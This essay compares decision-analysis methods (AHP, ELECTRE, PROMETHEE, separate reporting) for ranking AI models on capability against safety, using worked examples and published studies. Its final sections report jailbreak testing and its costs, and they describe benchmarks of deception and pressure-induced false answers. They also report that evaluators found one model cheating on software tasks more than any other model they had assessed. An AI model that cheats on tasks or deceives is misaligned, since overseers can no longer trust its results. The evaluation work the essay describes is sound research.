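Mazurek and Calvo take their example from a NASA manual. Astronauts compared 20 features of a planned lunar space station in pairs, saying only whether one was more important or the two were equal. NASA counted "more important" as 2. Mazurek and Calvo took six of the features and tried higher numbers without changing the astronauts' judgements. Using the eigenvector method, trash removal ranked just above a room table when "more important" counted as 2, with weights of 0.163 and 0.162. The order changed between 3 and 4, and at 6 the table led by 0.147 to 0.137.

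With the geometric mean, the two features tied at every setting. Mazurek and Calvo proved that this kind of reversal cannot happen with that method, because strengthening every judgement in the same way raises each row's geometric mean to the same power, which leaves the order unchanged. They recommend the geometric mean for any decision in which the strength of preferences might be rescaled.

One defence of the eigenvector is that the reversal occurs only in matrices that AHP's own consistency check would reject. The consistency ratio is 0.08 when "more important" is scored as 2, but it rises to about 0.21 at 3 and 0.63 at 6. However, the astronauts' answers are the same in each case, so whether they pass the check depends on the score the analyst picked for "more important".

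AI models raise a further problem that the geometric mean does not solve. Suppose a buyer says that capability is more important than either safeguards or honesty, and that those two are equally important. These answers are perfectly consistent whatever number the analyst uses for "more important", and both methods give the same weights.

| "More important" means | Weights for capability, safeguards and honesty | P | Q | Winner |
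|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 70 | 72.5 | Q |
| 3 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 74 | 72 | P |

The order of the criteria stays the same, but their relative weights shift enough to change which model wins. Anyone who publishes an AHP ranking based on verbal answers should therefore also publish how they converted those answers into numbers.

### Seven experts rank seven models

*Trustworthiness Evaluation of Large Language Models Using Multi-Criteria Decision Making* (Aksoy, Adem and Dağdeviren, 2025) used a form of AHP to rank seven language models, all since superseded. Its five criteria, taken from an existing framework, were fairness, robustness, integrity (protection against tampering), explainability and safety. Seven experts in computer science and statistics, working independently, compared the criteria and then scored the models.

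The researchers set the weights using "hesitant fuzzy" AHP, which lets an expert give a range such as "at least very high importance" instead of one number. They turned each range into a lower and an upper value from 0 to 6, averaged these across the experts, and calculated the weights from the midpoints. Fairness received the highest weight and explainability the lowest.

The averages hide considerable disagreement. One expert rated the importance of fairness relative to robustness between "no importance" and "medium importance", while another rated it between "very high" and "absolute". The pooled range was about "medium" to "very high".

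The same seven experts then gave each model a score from 1 to 10 on each criterion. The researchers averaged these scores, multiplied them by the weights and added them up.

| Model | Weighted total |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.77 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.82 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 5.63 |
| Llama 3.1 | 5.38 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.30 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 4.99 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 4.94 |

DeepSeek V3 scored only 3.00 for safety, which led the researchers to question its suitability for high-stakes uses. Yet its total was just 0.31 below Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. A reader who saw only the totals would have no reason to suspect a safety problem, although the paper also gives the separate scores.

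To test the ranking, Aksoy and colleagues recalculated it under 11 other sets of weights. They gave each criterion in turn a weight of 0.99 and then 0.90, dividing the remainder equally among the other four. They also tried equal weights. GPT-4o came first every time, and they describe it as the most robust solution to the decision problem.

The test is better evidence about the scores than about the weights. When one criterion has a weight of 0.99, the total is almost the same as the score on that criterion, so GPT-4o could have trailed by at most 0.09 points on it and still led overall. Averages of seven whole-number scores differ by at least a seventh of a point (0.14) unless they are equal, so GPT-4o must have scored at least as high as the other six models on every criterion. Any weights would therefore have put it at the top, and the AHP stage could affect only the order of the models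 below it.

The result therefore depends on the experts' scores, which are opinions. The researchers acknowledge that they used no model test results or user feedback. They say their method includes consistency checks but report no consistency ratio. Even a perfect ratio would show only that the comparisons between criteria were consistent, not that a model given 8 for robustness was robust.

General reputation may also have influenced the scores. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) warns that very similar scores on quite different criteria can indicate a halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises every score. In the trust study, one famous model came first or tied for first on all five criteria, and its predecessor came second overall. Aksoy and colleagues themselves suggest that trust may depend partly on how long a model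 has been on the market.

### Uses of AHP on language models in 2026

In some later work, experts judge specific model outputs. In *An Integrated AHP–Fuzzy AHP Evaluation Framework for Large Language Models*, Jović, Domazet and colleagues (2026) had five models each write one lecture on each of three software engineering topics. Eight experts graded the 15 lectures on six criteria. Accuracy had a weight of 0.405, depth, examples and clarity of teaching had 0.1735 each, and presentation and style had the lowest weights. The consistency ratio for the six criteria was 0.03.

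AHP also set the value of each grade, which makes the trade-offs easy to see. A perfect lecture scored 0.525. A lecture that was perfect except for minor inaccuracies scored 0.427, almost the same as the 0.434 for a fully accurate lecture with slightly less depth and slightly weaker examples. A lecturer who would never give students an inaccurate text, however good the examples, should reject that trade-off.

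Jović and colleagues ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first on all three topics, ahead of GPT-4o, whereas Aksoy and colleagues had ranked GPT-4o well ahead of Claude. The results are compatible because Jović's study assessed the quality of lectures and Aksoy's assessed general trustworthiness. Jović and colleagues had no criterion for safety, so their ranking would be of little use to the regulator.

In *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process*, He, Smirnov and colleagues (2026) replaced the human judges with language models. The models compared criteria in pairs and used the resulting weights to decide which of two answers was better. They were tested on 620 pairs of answers for which the better answer was known. The weakest judge, a 20-billion-parameter model, improved from 69.8% correct with direct scoring to 75.4% with a fuzzy version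 of AHP. The strongest got 87.4% with direct scoring on a 1-to-10 scale, and no version of AHP improved on that.

Breaking a judgement into parts therefore seems to help a weak judge more than a strong one. But the consistency ratio is poor evidence of careful judgement in this setting. He and colleagues relaxed the limit to 0.15, and when a matrix failed, their software adjusted the conflicting entries and tested it again. *Transforming User Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators* (2026) describes a system that calculates every comparison from statistical distances in the data, so its matrices are consistent by design but contain no human judgement about what matters.

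Some authors recommend AHP but do not use it for their own rankings. The framework for agentic platforms suggests pairwise comparison for real purchasing decisions but gives its nine criteria equal weight. *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* (2026), a scoring scheme for financial uses, lists AHP as one of five ways to set weights. With seven criteria, each expert would make 21 comparisons. CM-LRS also uses equal weights for its headline scores, on the grounds that the leading models are so far ahead of the baseline that no plausible weights would reverse the result. That is a good reason to skip the comparisons, but it doesn't help a buyer choose between P and Q.

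### Does AHP ignore the range of scores?

The most serious objection to AHP concerns how people compare the criteria. Saaty's family had to say which of two criteria was more important to its satisfaction with a house, without being told to consider how much the three houses differed on each one. In *Remarks on the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, Dyer (1990) argued that the method's rankings are arbitrary because it assumes people can weight the criteria independently of what lies below them in the hierarchy.

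The agency's statement that capability and safeguards are "equally important" shows the difficulty, because the exchange rate it implies depends on how the scores are scaled. A capability point was worth one safeguards point on the original scores and two on the stretched ones. Classic AHP scales the options' values on each criterion so that they add up to 1. The three models' capability scores add up to 239 and their safeguards scores to 178, so under this scaling a capability point is worth 178/239, or about 0.74, of a safeguards point.

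The classic AHP scaling can change which model ranks first. A buyer with weights of 0.65, 0.25 and 0.1 would choose P on the original scores, by 74.5 to 72.5, but Q after the scaling, by 0.339 to 0.332.

Saaty replies that the scaling does account for differences between the options. If every fruit in a bowl is equally red, redness gives each one the same share and has no effect on the ranking. If only a few are red, redness can decide the ranking. This addresses the case of the regulator who cares enormously about honesty when all the models are almost equally honest, because the models would get nearly equal shares.

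However, the scaling depends on ratios between scores, and many test scores have no natural zero. With Elo ratings of 1812 and 1500, the first model gets a share 1.21 times as large as the second. If the analyst first subtracts 500 from both, as Artificial Analysis does in its index, the first gets 1.31 times as much, only because the scale starts at a different point. A defender can answer that experts should judge the ratio directly instead of calculating it, but then the result depends on how well they can say how many times better one model is.

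Saaty and colleagues also reject the premise of the objection. They argue that the weights in value theory are merely "scaling constants" that depend on the available options, while AHP's weights can represent real importance. They accept that some attributes have mattered for so long that their importance no longer depends on any particular option. A regulator with a legal duty to prevent misuse might well see safeguards this way, and would not want to revise its principles each time a company released a model.

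People do talk about their values this way, but an analyst who multiplies the weights by scores and adds them up sets an exchange rate between the criteria, whatever the stakeholder meant by the weights. If the agency would reject that rate on seeing it, calling the weights "importance" does not justify the ranking.

The analyst can avoid most of the problem by keeping AHP's comparisons but asking how many times more valuable one improvement is than another, instead of asking about importance. The improvements are the same stated ones used in swing weighting.

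| | Capability, 70 to 90 | Safeguards, 40 to 80 | Honesty, 60 to 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 70 to 90 | 1 | 1/2 | 4 |
| Safeguards, 40 to 80 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Honesty, 60 to 70 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1 |

These answers are consistent, and they give weights of 0.308, 0.615 and 0.077 for the stretched scores, the same as the agency's swing weights. The agency still compares only two things at a time, and the analyst can still check for contradictions. The answers also refer to changes people can picture, as long as someone explains what safeguards scores of 40 and 80 mean in practice.

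### When the winner is worst on the main criterion

Better weights do not prevent compensation, because AHP still multiplies scores by weights and adds the results. In Saaty's example, financing had the highest weight of the eight criteria, at 0.333. House A scored worst on financing, at 0.072 against 0.650 for House B and 0.278 for House C. It still won, with a total of 0.396 to B's 0.341 and C's 0.263, mainly because of its size and neighbourhood. Saaty notes that this was unexpected, and the family bought House A.

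A family can decide that a large house in a pleasant area is worth an expensive loan. But if a stakeholder used the same weighted scoring to choose an AI model and ranked safeguards against misuse first, the model with the weakest safeguards could still score highest.

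## The case for outranking methods

Bernard Roy, a French operations researcher, developed outranking methods in the 1960s to limit the kind of compensation that ranked the house with the worst financing first for Saaty's family. He was advising a consultancy on how firms should choose new activities, and the team had run into trouble with weighted sums. His first method, ELECTRE, is named from the French for "elimination and choice translating reality" and has since grown into a family of methods.

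An outranking method compares models two at a time. One model outranks another if there is enough support for the claim that it is at least as good, and no strong enough reason to reject it. If each model outranks the other, the stakeholder is indifferent between them. If neither outranks the other, they are incomparable, a result that a weighted sum cannot give.

### Why a total can mislead

Figueira, Greco and colleagues (2010), in *ELECTRE Methods*, a paper that Roy co-wrote, give an example with two options and four equally weighted criteria.

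| Option | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Criterion 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.5 | 9.5 | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| B | 8.3 | 8.3 | 7.3 | 8.5 |

A wins by 8.125 to 8.1 because its small leads on three criteria together outweigh a deficit of 3.1 on the fourth. The order would also flip if B's third score rose from 7.3 to 7.5, a change that may be no more than measurement error. B would then win by 8.15 to 8.125. AI test results have the same problem. Anthropic's scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0 had standard errors of up to two points, so a half-point lead is almost no evidence that one model is better, but a weighted sum still includes it.

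A supporter of the weighted sum could answer that the order of A and B hardly matters because they are nearly tied. That is fair if readers see the totals, but less so if they see only the ranking.

Roy (1991) argues in *The Outranking Approach and the Foundations of ELECTRE Methods* that some pairs of options should not be ranked against each other. In one example, an option scores 55, 46, 48, 54 and 55 on five criteria, and another scores 90, 90, 90, 10 and 10. An equally weighted average would favour the second by 58 to 51.6. Roy would not accept that either is at least as good as the other without more information about what the decision-maker wants. The decision-maker may have conflicting convictions, or may be as vaguely defined as "the public", in whose name a regulator acts.

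Decision analysts like Keeney would keep asking about trade-offs until the stakeholder could answer. Figueira and colleagues doubt that a stable answer always exists beforehand, and think the analyst and the stakeholder partly build the preferences together. The experiments in which people failed to adjust their weights to the range of scores give this view some support. If the view is right, an exact figure such as the software firm's 3.5 safeguards points per capability point may depend a good deal on how the analyst asked.

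### How ELECTRE tests a claim

To test whether model a outranks model b, an analyst takes these steps:

1. On each criterion, the analyst looks at how far a falls short of b. A shortfall no larger than the indifference threshold, q, is too small to matter, so a still counts as at least as good. A shortfall as large as the preference threshold, p, is a real defeat. For a shortfall d between the two, a gets a fraction of the criterion's weight, (p − d)/(p − q).
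2. The analyst adds up the weights in a's favour. The sum is the concordance index, which runs from 0 to 1.
3. The analyst looks for a veto. If a falls short on any criterion by more than that criterion's veto threshold, the claim fails, whatever the other scores are.
4. If there is no veto, the claim holds as long as the concordance index reaches a chosen concordance threshold. Roy suggests a value between 0.6 and 0.8.

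Figueira and colleagues apply this to A and B with an indifference threshold of 1, a preference threshold of 2 and a veto threshold of 3. B trails A by 1.2 on each of the first two criteria, so it gets 0.8 of their weight, and its concordance index is 0.9. (The paper prints 0.8 because of an addition error.) A's index is 0.75, but its deficit of 3.1 on the fourth criterion triggers the veto. B therefore outranks A, and moving B's third score between 7.1 and 7.5 doesn't change that result.

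The example is only partly reassuring, because 3.1 is barely above the veto threshold. If B's fourth score were 8.3 instead of 8.5, there would be no veto, and the two options would be indifferent at a concordance threshold of 0.7. A small change can still alter the result, but now only near a threshold.

A later version, ELECTRE III, deals with this by making opposition gradual. The discordance index, D, rises from 0 at the preference threshold to 1 at the veto threshold. If it exceeds the concordance index c, it reduces the credibility of the claim to

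σ = c × (1 − D)/(1 − c)

If there are several such criteria, the analyst multiplies by one fraction for each. If A's deficit were 2.9, D would be 0.9 and the credibility of the claim in A's favor would be 0.75 × 0.1/0.25 = 0.3. The claim would still fail by a wide margin, as it should, because the deficit has barely changed.

### P, Q and R again

Suppose that every difference in the three AI models' scores is meaningful, the concordance threshold is 0.6, and a safeguards deficit of more than 30 points is a veto. The software firm gives capability a weight of 0.7, safeguards 0.2 and honesty 0.1. The six possible claims then turn out as follows.

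| Claim | Weight in favour | Safeguards deficit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| P outranks Q | 0.7 | 40 | vetoed |
| P outranks R | 0.7 | 18 | holds |
| R outranks Q | 0.7 | 22 | holds |
| Q outranks P | 0.3 | none | too little support |
| R outranks P | 0.3 | none | too little support |
| Q outranks R | 0.3 | none | too little support |

P outranks R and R outranks Q, but P does not outrank Q. The relation is not transitive because the firm can tolerate deficits of 18 and 22 points separately, but not their total of 40. The decision theorist Denis Bouyssou notes that outranking relations are in general neither transitive nor complete, so some pairs remain incomparable. P and Q are one such pair, although the weighted sum put P ahead by 77 to 72.

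Q outranks both other models for the public agency, with 0.6 of the weight in its favor, and for the safety regulator, with 0.9.

### Weights as votes

Roy compares a criterion's weight to the number of representatives who support a point of view in a vote. As in a vote, the size of a lead makes no difference once the lead is clear. P gets the firm's full capability weight of 0.7 for leading Q by 20 points, and R gets the same weight for leading Q by 9.

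The weights can therefore be a poor guide to influence. The firm's capability weight exceeds the threshold of 0.6, while safeguards and honesty together reach only 0.3, so capability decides every comparison unless there is a veto. It would do so with any weight from 0.6 to 1. For the agency, any two of the three criteria reach the threshold, but no single one does, so honesty, with a weight of 0.2, has as much influence as capability or safeguards, each with 0.4.

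These weights do avoid the problem that made "equally important" ambiguous because, as Roy points out, they do not depend on the units or range of the scores. If an analyst rescales the safeguards scores from 40–80 to 0–100, the veto threshold has to change from 30 to 75, but the weights and results stay the same.

The drawback is that a small advantage on one criterion can outweigh a large disadvantage on another, as long as the disadvantage is below the veto threshold. Suppose P scored 80 for capability and 28 for safeguards. For the firm, P would still outrank R, despite leading by only one point on capability and trailing by 30 on safeguards. R would win on the weighted sum, by 73.3 to 67.6. An indifference threshold of 5 points on capability would help only a little. R would then outrank P too, so the firm would be indifferent between them, although R had much better safeguards and practically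 the same capability.

### From comparisons to a shortlist

The early version ELECTRE I and its successor ELECTRE IS turn the comparisons into a shortlist called the kernel. No model in the kernel outranks another, and every model outside it is outranked by at least one model inside. The shortlist is Q alone for the agency and the regulator, and P and Q for the firm.

The firm's shortlist oddly includes Q but not R, even though R outranks Q. R drops out because P outranks it, while Q stays because nothing else on the shortlist outranks it. If the managers then reject P because of its safeguards score of 40, the shortlist leaves them with Q, although their own comparisons favour R over Q. They should go back to the six claims, which an assessor ought to publish with the shortlist.

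Sometimes there is no kernel. A majority of criteria can favour model a over b, another majority b over c, and a third c over a. If three models form such a circle, no shortlist meets both conditions. Majorities of voters can produce the same paradox, and Figueira and colleagues cite a calculation that puts the chance of it at 50% in an election with 25 voters and 11 candidates.

### Sorting models into categories

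ELECTRE TRI compares each model with fixed standards instead of with other models. *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model* (Ersek Uyanık, 2023) describes how it works. The stakeholder defines ordered categories and, for each boundary between them, a profile listing the scores a model at that boundary would have. Under the more common "pessimistic" rule, a model goes into the highest category for which it outranks the profile at the lower boundary.

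Suppose the profile for "recommended" is 75 for capability, 75 for safeguards and 65 for honesty, and the profile for "acceptable" is 60, 50 and 55. A model that fails both is "not advised". With a simple version of the method and the same concordance threshold of 0.6 and 30-point safeguards veto, the three stakeholders get these results.

| Stakeholder | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software firm | acceptable | acceptable | recommended |
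| Public agency | acceptable | recommended | acceptable |
| Safety regulator | not advised | recommended | acceptable |

The firm would recommend only R, although no set of weights can put R first in a weighted sum and the kernel leaves it out. P is 35 points below the "recommended" standard for safeguards, which is enough to trigger a veto. Q is 5 points below the standard for capability, the criterion to which the firm gives most of the weight. R meets the capability standard and is 17 points below the one for safeguards, a shortfall the firm can tolerate.

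However, P is "acceptable" to both the firm and the agency even though its safeguards score is 40 and the profile for that category sets 50. The 10-point shortfall is too small to trigger a veto, and the other criteria carry enough weight to put P in the category. A reader who saw only the label would assume that P met the minimum. The assessor could set a much tighter veto at the lower boundary, or list, next to each model's category, every standard the model misses.

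A second, "optimistic" rule starts from the bottom and stops at the first profile that outranks the model without being outranked in return. This rule would move P up to "recommended" for the firm and change no other result. The two rules give different results for P because P and the "recommended" profile are incomparable, so publishing both results would show the firm that P is a mixed case.

Figueira and colleagues suggest categories that would suit AI models well. They range from actions that are never advised, through those that first need significant or slight changes, to those advised without reservation. Each assignment depends only on the model's own scores and the profiles, so a new release can't move older models between categories. ELECTRE's rankings, by contrast, can change when options are added or removed. AI companies' safety policies also use fixed thresholds, but for dangerous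 capabilities.

### PROMETHEE, and how the trade-off disappears again

PROMETHEE, which Jean-Pierre Brans introduced in 1982, also compares options in pairs. Most writers group it with the outranking methods, although Roy says its relations are not outranking relations in the strict sense. For each criterion, the stakeholder chooses a preference function, which converts one model's lead over another into a number from 0 to 1. The simplest, the "usual" function, gives 1 for any lead, however small. *Comparison of indicators to evaluate the performance of climate models* (2023) uses it to rank climate models. With a linear function, the number rises with the size of the lead until it reaches 1 at a preference threshold.

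The analyst multiplies these numbers by the weights and adds them up to get π(a, b), the overall strength of preference for a over b. Model a's positive flow, φ⁺, is the average of π(a, b) over all the other models b, and its negative flow, φ⁻, is the average of π(b, a). Its net flow is φ⁺ − φ⁻. With the usual function, the firm's results are as follows.

| Model | Positive flow | Negative flow | Net flow |
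|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| R | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Q | 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.4 |

PROMETHEE II ranks the models by net flow, which gives P, R, Q, the same order as the weighted sum. It has no veto, and its ranking doesn't show the 40-point gap in safeguards. P already has the lowest safeguards score, so that score could fall from 40 to 0 without changing any model's net flow. The weighted sum is stricter, and P would lose first place under it if its safeguards score fell below about 21.5.

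The analyst can split the net flow by criterion. P's 0.4 is the sum of 0.7 from capability, −0.2 from safeguards and −0.1 from honesty. The split shows that P loses to both rivals on safeguards, but not by how much.

PROMETHEE I is more cautious because it ranks one model above another only if the positive and negative flows agree, and otherwise treats the two as incomparable. With the usual function, this makes no difference unless some scores tie, because each model's two flows add up to 1 and so produce the same order. It can matter with other functions. If the agency uses a linear function that reaches 1 at a lead of 20 points, P has a slightly higher positive flow than R (0.31 to 0.29) but a higher negative flow (0.45 to 0.34). PROMETHEE I then treats P and R as incomparable, while PROMETHEE II ranks R higher because its net flow is −0.05 and P's is −0.14.

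Comparing models in pairs is therefore not enough to keep a trade-off visible. P's weak safeguards stay visible in ELECTRE because it has a veto and can leave P and Q incomparable. Someone who picks an outranking method to protect safety, but then uses PROMETHEE II for its convenient ranking, loses both features.

### Who sets the thresholds?

Outranking methods need many numbers to represent people's preferences. By Ersek Uyanık's count, the full version of ELECTRE TRI needs 3n + np + 1 numbers for n criteria and p categories. That is 19 for three criteria and three categories, and it would be 50 for the seven areas in Anthropic's system card and four categories. *Preference Incorporation into Many-Objective Optimization* (2021) says the difficulty of finding precise values is perhaps the strongest criticism of outranking models, especially if the decision-maker is public opinion or a mixed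 group. A public agency choosing an AI model is close to that case.

Roy replies that leaving out the thresholds is also a choice. A weighted sum in effect sets the indifference threshold at 0, and a less arbitrary value is often easy to find. This is a good answer for AI models, because the tests' standard errors are a guide to how large the indifference threshold should be. But test results can't determine how large a deficit in safeguards should trigger a veto.

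Roy recommends using a range instead of a single value for numbers like that. The analyst starts from the middle, tries combinations of the extremes, and reports which conclusions still hold. Dias and Clímaco take the same approach to cases in which people cannot set weights, vetoes or even scores precisely, and look for outranking claims that hold for every acceptable combination of values. The firm's veto holds up fairly well under this test.

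| Safeguards veto | Firm's shortlist |
|---|---|
| Less than 18 points | P, Q and R |
| From 18 to just under 40 points | P and Q |
| 40 points or more | P |

The results are more sensitive to the concordance threshold. The agency's support for Q is exactly 0.6, so at a threshold of 0.65, well within Roy's suggested range, no model outranks any other for the agency. The firm's outranking claims also fail above 0.7.

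Ersek Uyanık argues that analysts should ask people to place examples in categories instead of asking them for parameter values. An example might be a model that meets the standards for capability and honesty but misses the one for safeguards. The answers show which combinations of criteria are enough to qualify a model for a category. These questions are much easier to understand, but the number of possible sets of sufficient combinations grows from 168 with four criteria to about 2.4 trillion with seven. Good questions rule out many of these sets at once, but Ersek Uyanık still considers the number and difficulty of the questions the main obstacle to using the approach in practice.

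### Choosing a veto to get an answer

The table of vetoes also shows how to cheat. A manager who wants P can set the safeguards veto at 40 points and get a shortlist of P alone. Adding a new veto can also change the result. Suppose P's developer persuades the regulator to adopt a capability veto at 15 points, plausibly arguing that a much weaker model can't replace a strong one. Q trails P by 20 points on capability, so it no longer outranks P. Q still outranks R, so the regulator's shortlist grows from Q alone to P and Q, even though the regulator gives capability a weight of only 0.1.

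To catch this, Roy suggests that the analyst compare the order of the criteria by weight with their order by strictness of veto, and ask for a clear explanation wherever the two differ. A regulator may have a good reason to give its least important criterion the strictest veto, but it would have to explain that reason. It also helps to set the vetoes before seeing any scores, and to describe in words what a 30-point deficit in safeguards means.

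A more basic weakness is that ELECTRE's veto depends on the gap between two models' scores, so it does not guarantee a minimum standard. If Q were not on the market, P would outrank R and be the firm's only choice, and no veto would flag P's safeguards score of 40. An organisation that thinks 40 is dangerous should set a minimum score or use a strict veto against a profile in ELECTRE TRI.

### When people want a winner

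Many people who ask for an assessment expect to learn which model is best. The firm has to buy a model, and a shortlist of two out of three rules out only one. Figueira and colleagues accept that ELECTRE is unsuitable when decision-makers need a score for every option, and that other methods may be better when all the criteria are quantitative. They also consider ELECTRE better suited to problems with more than five criteria, so it is less suited to the example of P, Q and R.

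The case for outranking methods is that a single score implies more than the evidence can support. When P and Q are left incomparable, the firm's managers can see that they still have to decide whether 20 points of capability are worth a 40-point deficit in safeguards. With a weighted sum, they may make this decision without noticing. The argument is strong when someone with authority will read the assessment and think about it. A programmer choosing a model for a small project probably won't, and would be better off with a ranking and a clear warning.

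In 2010, Figueira and colleagues knew of no convincing way to get scores from outranking. *Electre-Score* (2019) proposed what it presents as the first such method, which keeps veto thresholds in the comparisons used to produce the scores. These thresholds could prevent some bad rankings, but a reader who sees only the final score still needs to know whether a veto affected it.

### Uses on AI models

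Published applications of ELECTRE or PROMETHEE to AI models seem rare. *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings Across Learning Tasks, Languages* (Gjorgjevikj, Koroušić Seljak and Eftimov, 2026) uses PROMETHEE II to compare text-embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that software can search or group it. The paper tests whether the leaders of a public benchmark would still lead under a different way of combining the results.

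The researchers used five ranking procedures, including a weighted sum and PROMETHEE II with two preference functions. They combined each with three ways of setting weights, making 15 ranking schemes. They also varied the datasets by grouping those with highly correlated results and drawing one from each group. Their detailed analysis covered nine tasks in English, French, German, Hindi and Spanish.

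Only a small group of models did well across tasks, schemes and selections of data. In grouping French texts by topic, for example, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and llama-embed-nemotron-8b stayed near the top throughout, while multilingual-e5-large ranked low and its position varied a lot. A ranking that holds across 15 schemes is more credible than one that depends on a simple average.

However, the study provides little evidence about trade-offs between safety and capability. Its criteria were datasets, none of which measured safety. Its weights were either equal or calculated from the scores, so they did not represent any stakeholder's priorities. PROMETHEE II also gives a complete ranking with no vetoes, so the study did not use the features that distinguish Roy's approach.

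Researchers who consider stakeholders or safety have tended to use other methods. *Seclens* (2026) evaluates how well language models detect security vulnerabilities from the perspective of five roles, such as chief information security officer. It gives each role its own weights on a shared pool of 35 measures, drawing on AHP and on TOPSIS, which ranks options by their distance from an ideal one. Aksoy and colleagues included safety in their trust rankings, but DeepSeek V3 still finished just ahead of Mistral Large 2 on their weighted total, despite DeepSeek's low safety score. A safety veto would have prevented that result if Mistral's safety score was high enough, and the ranking itself would then have reflected the researchers' warning about DeepSeek.

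## The case for reporting safety and capability separately

ELECTRE gave the software firm's managers a shortlist of P and Q to choose from. Supporters of separate reporting would stop before making a shortlist and publish safety and capability results side by side, with no overall score. They would use pass-or-fail thresholds for the gravest risks, such as help with biological weapons.

The main argument for reporting safety and capability separately is that the organisation using a model should decide how to trade one against the other. For example, how much protection against misuse a hospital should give up for a more capable model depends on its patients, legal duties and other defences, which a testing company knows little about.

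There is also a reason to distrust total scores for safety in particular. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) links the single score to a tradition of maximising capability, in which the highest scorer counts as the state of the art. Safety benchmarks are meant to reduce risk. An average may be a fair guide to how useful a model is, but someone who wants to misuse the model needs only one method that works, so strong resistance to most kinds of attack does not make up for weakness against one.

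### Plotting P, Q and R

Each row of the performance table is already a profile, because it lists a model's score on every criterion. A two-axis plot makes two of the criteria easier to compare. With capability along the bottom and safeguards up the side, P is at the lower right, Q is at the upper left, and R is between them. R has a capability score of 79. At that score, a straight line from Q to P gives a safeguards score of 62, and R is only 4 points lower. R looks like a reasonable compromise on the plot, even though no set of weights could put it first.

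The slope of the line also shows that moving from Q to P loses two safeguards points for each capability point gained. This doesn't imply that anyone should accept that trade-off.

But this plot leaves out honesty. Showing every pair of criteria would take three plots, and the seven areas in Anthropic's system card would take 21. A publisher who wants a single plot has to merge several tests into each axis, as Artificial Analysis does when it plots its Safety Index against its Intelligence Index. The Safety Index merges five evaluations and for now covers only harms that almost everyone condemns. It deliberately leaves out bias and manipulation, where the right response is a matter of judgement, and data privacy, where the right response depends on context. A model could therefore score well on the safety axis and still manipulate its users.

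### The AI Dashboard

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, launched its AI Dashboard in late 2025 with separate leaderboards for text, vision and risk. The text index covers five tests, including coding and abstract reasoning, and the vision index covers five, including navigation and puzzle solving. The Risk Index averages six tests on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. The center's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes the six risk tests as follows:

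| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test, refusal set | how useful the model is for dual-use biology questions |
| Agent Red Teaming | resistance to jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards |
| Humanity's Last Exam, miscalibration | overconfidence on difficult academic questions |
| MASK | how easily pressure makes the model give deliberately false answers |
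| Machiavelli | strategic deception in text-based scenarios |
| TextQuests Harm | intentionally harmful actions in text adventure games |

At the time, Google's Gemini 3 Pro led both capability leaderboards but came ninth on risk. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 averaged second place on capability and was the safest model, with a Risk Index of 33.6. An overall ranking could have put either model ahead, depending on how much weight it gave to risk. With separate leaderboards, a buyer could see that the most capable model was far from the safest, and that the safest was nearly as capable. Ranks do not show the size of a gap, though, so a buyer would also need the scores.

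### Averages within the safety column

The Risk Index is itself a weighted sum that gives its six tests equal weight. If a model became 30 points more helpful with dual-use virology and 30 points less overconfident on exam questions, its Risk Index would not change. A regulator would regard a model that scored 33.6 on every test as very different from one that scored 90 on jailbreaks and about 22 on each of the others, but both would have Opus 4.5's average of 33.6.

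This has happened with a real safety average. HELM Safety, a Stanford benchmark, averages the scores from five tests on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is safer. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists the scores for several models from that year. One of the tests, HarmBench, checks whether a model complies with harmful requests.

| Model | HarmBench | Average of the other four tests | Published average |
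|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Grok-4 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.84 |

Almost every model did well on the other four tests, so they did little to separate the models but still made up four fifths of the average. Gemini 2.5 Pro trailed GPT-5 by 0.33 on HarmBench but by only 0.07 overall. Grok-4 scored just 0.40 on HarmBench, yet its average of 0.84 looks respectable.

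Reporting safety and capability separately solves only part of the problem. A publisher who objects to trading safety against capability but averages every kind of risk together still has to justify the relative weights of those risks.

### Reporting each result

GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, illustrates why one safety score may be too few. It scored 45.5% on Humanity's Last Exam, just behind Claude Fable 5's 46.8%. Before the release, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had found universal jailbreaks for the model's cyber capabilities within hours. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works across many harmful requests. OpenAI says it fixed the problem. But METR, a nonprofit that assesses the capabilities and risks of AI, also found that the model cheated more than any other public model it had assessed, according to the Center for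 AI Safety's *AISN #77*.

Testers at the research group FAR.AI tried to break the safeguards of four leading models under identical conditions. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 withstood every attack, and the testers estimated that a universal jailbreak for either would cost at least $14,000. Breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.5 cost less than $300. In Grok's weakest area it cost only $24, which an average across areas would have hidden.

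GPT-5.6 Sol's resistance to misuse might reassure the safety regulator. The software firm would have more reason to worry about the cheating, because METR saw it on software tasks. Merging the two findings into one safety score would make the model look mediocre to both and hide the finding each needed.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports results for newer models one at a time, and its front page gives no overall score. It lists these results for three models from November 2026, where lower is better.

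| Model | Chemical misuse, break rate per attempt | Biological misuse, break rate per attempt | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

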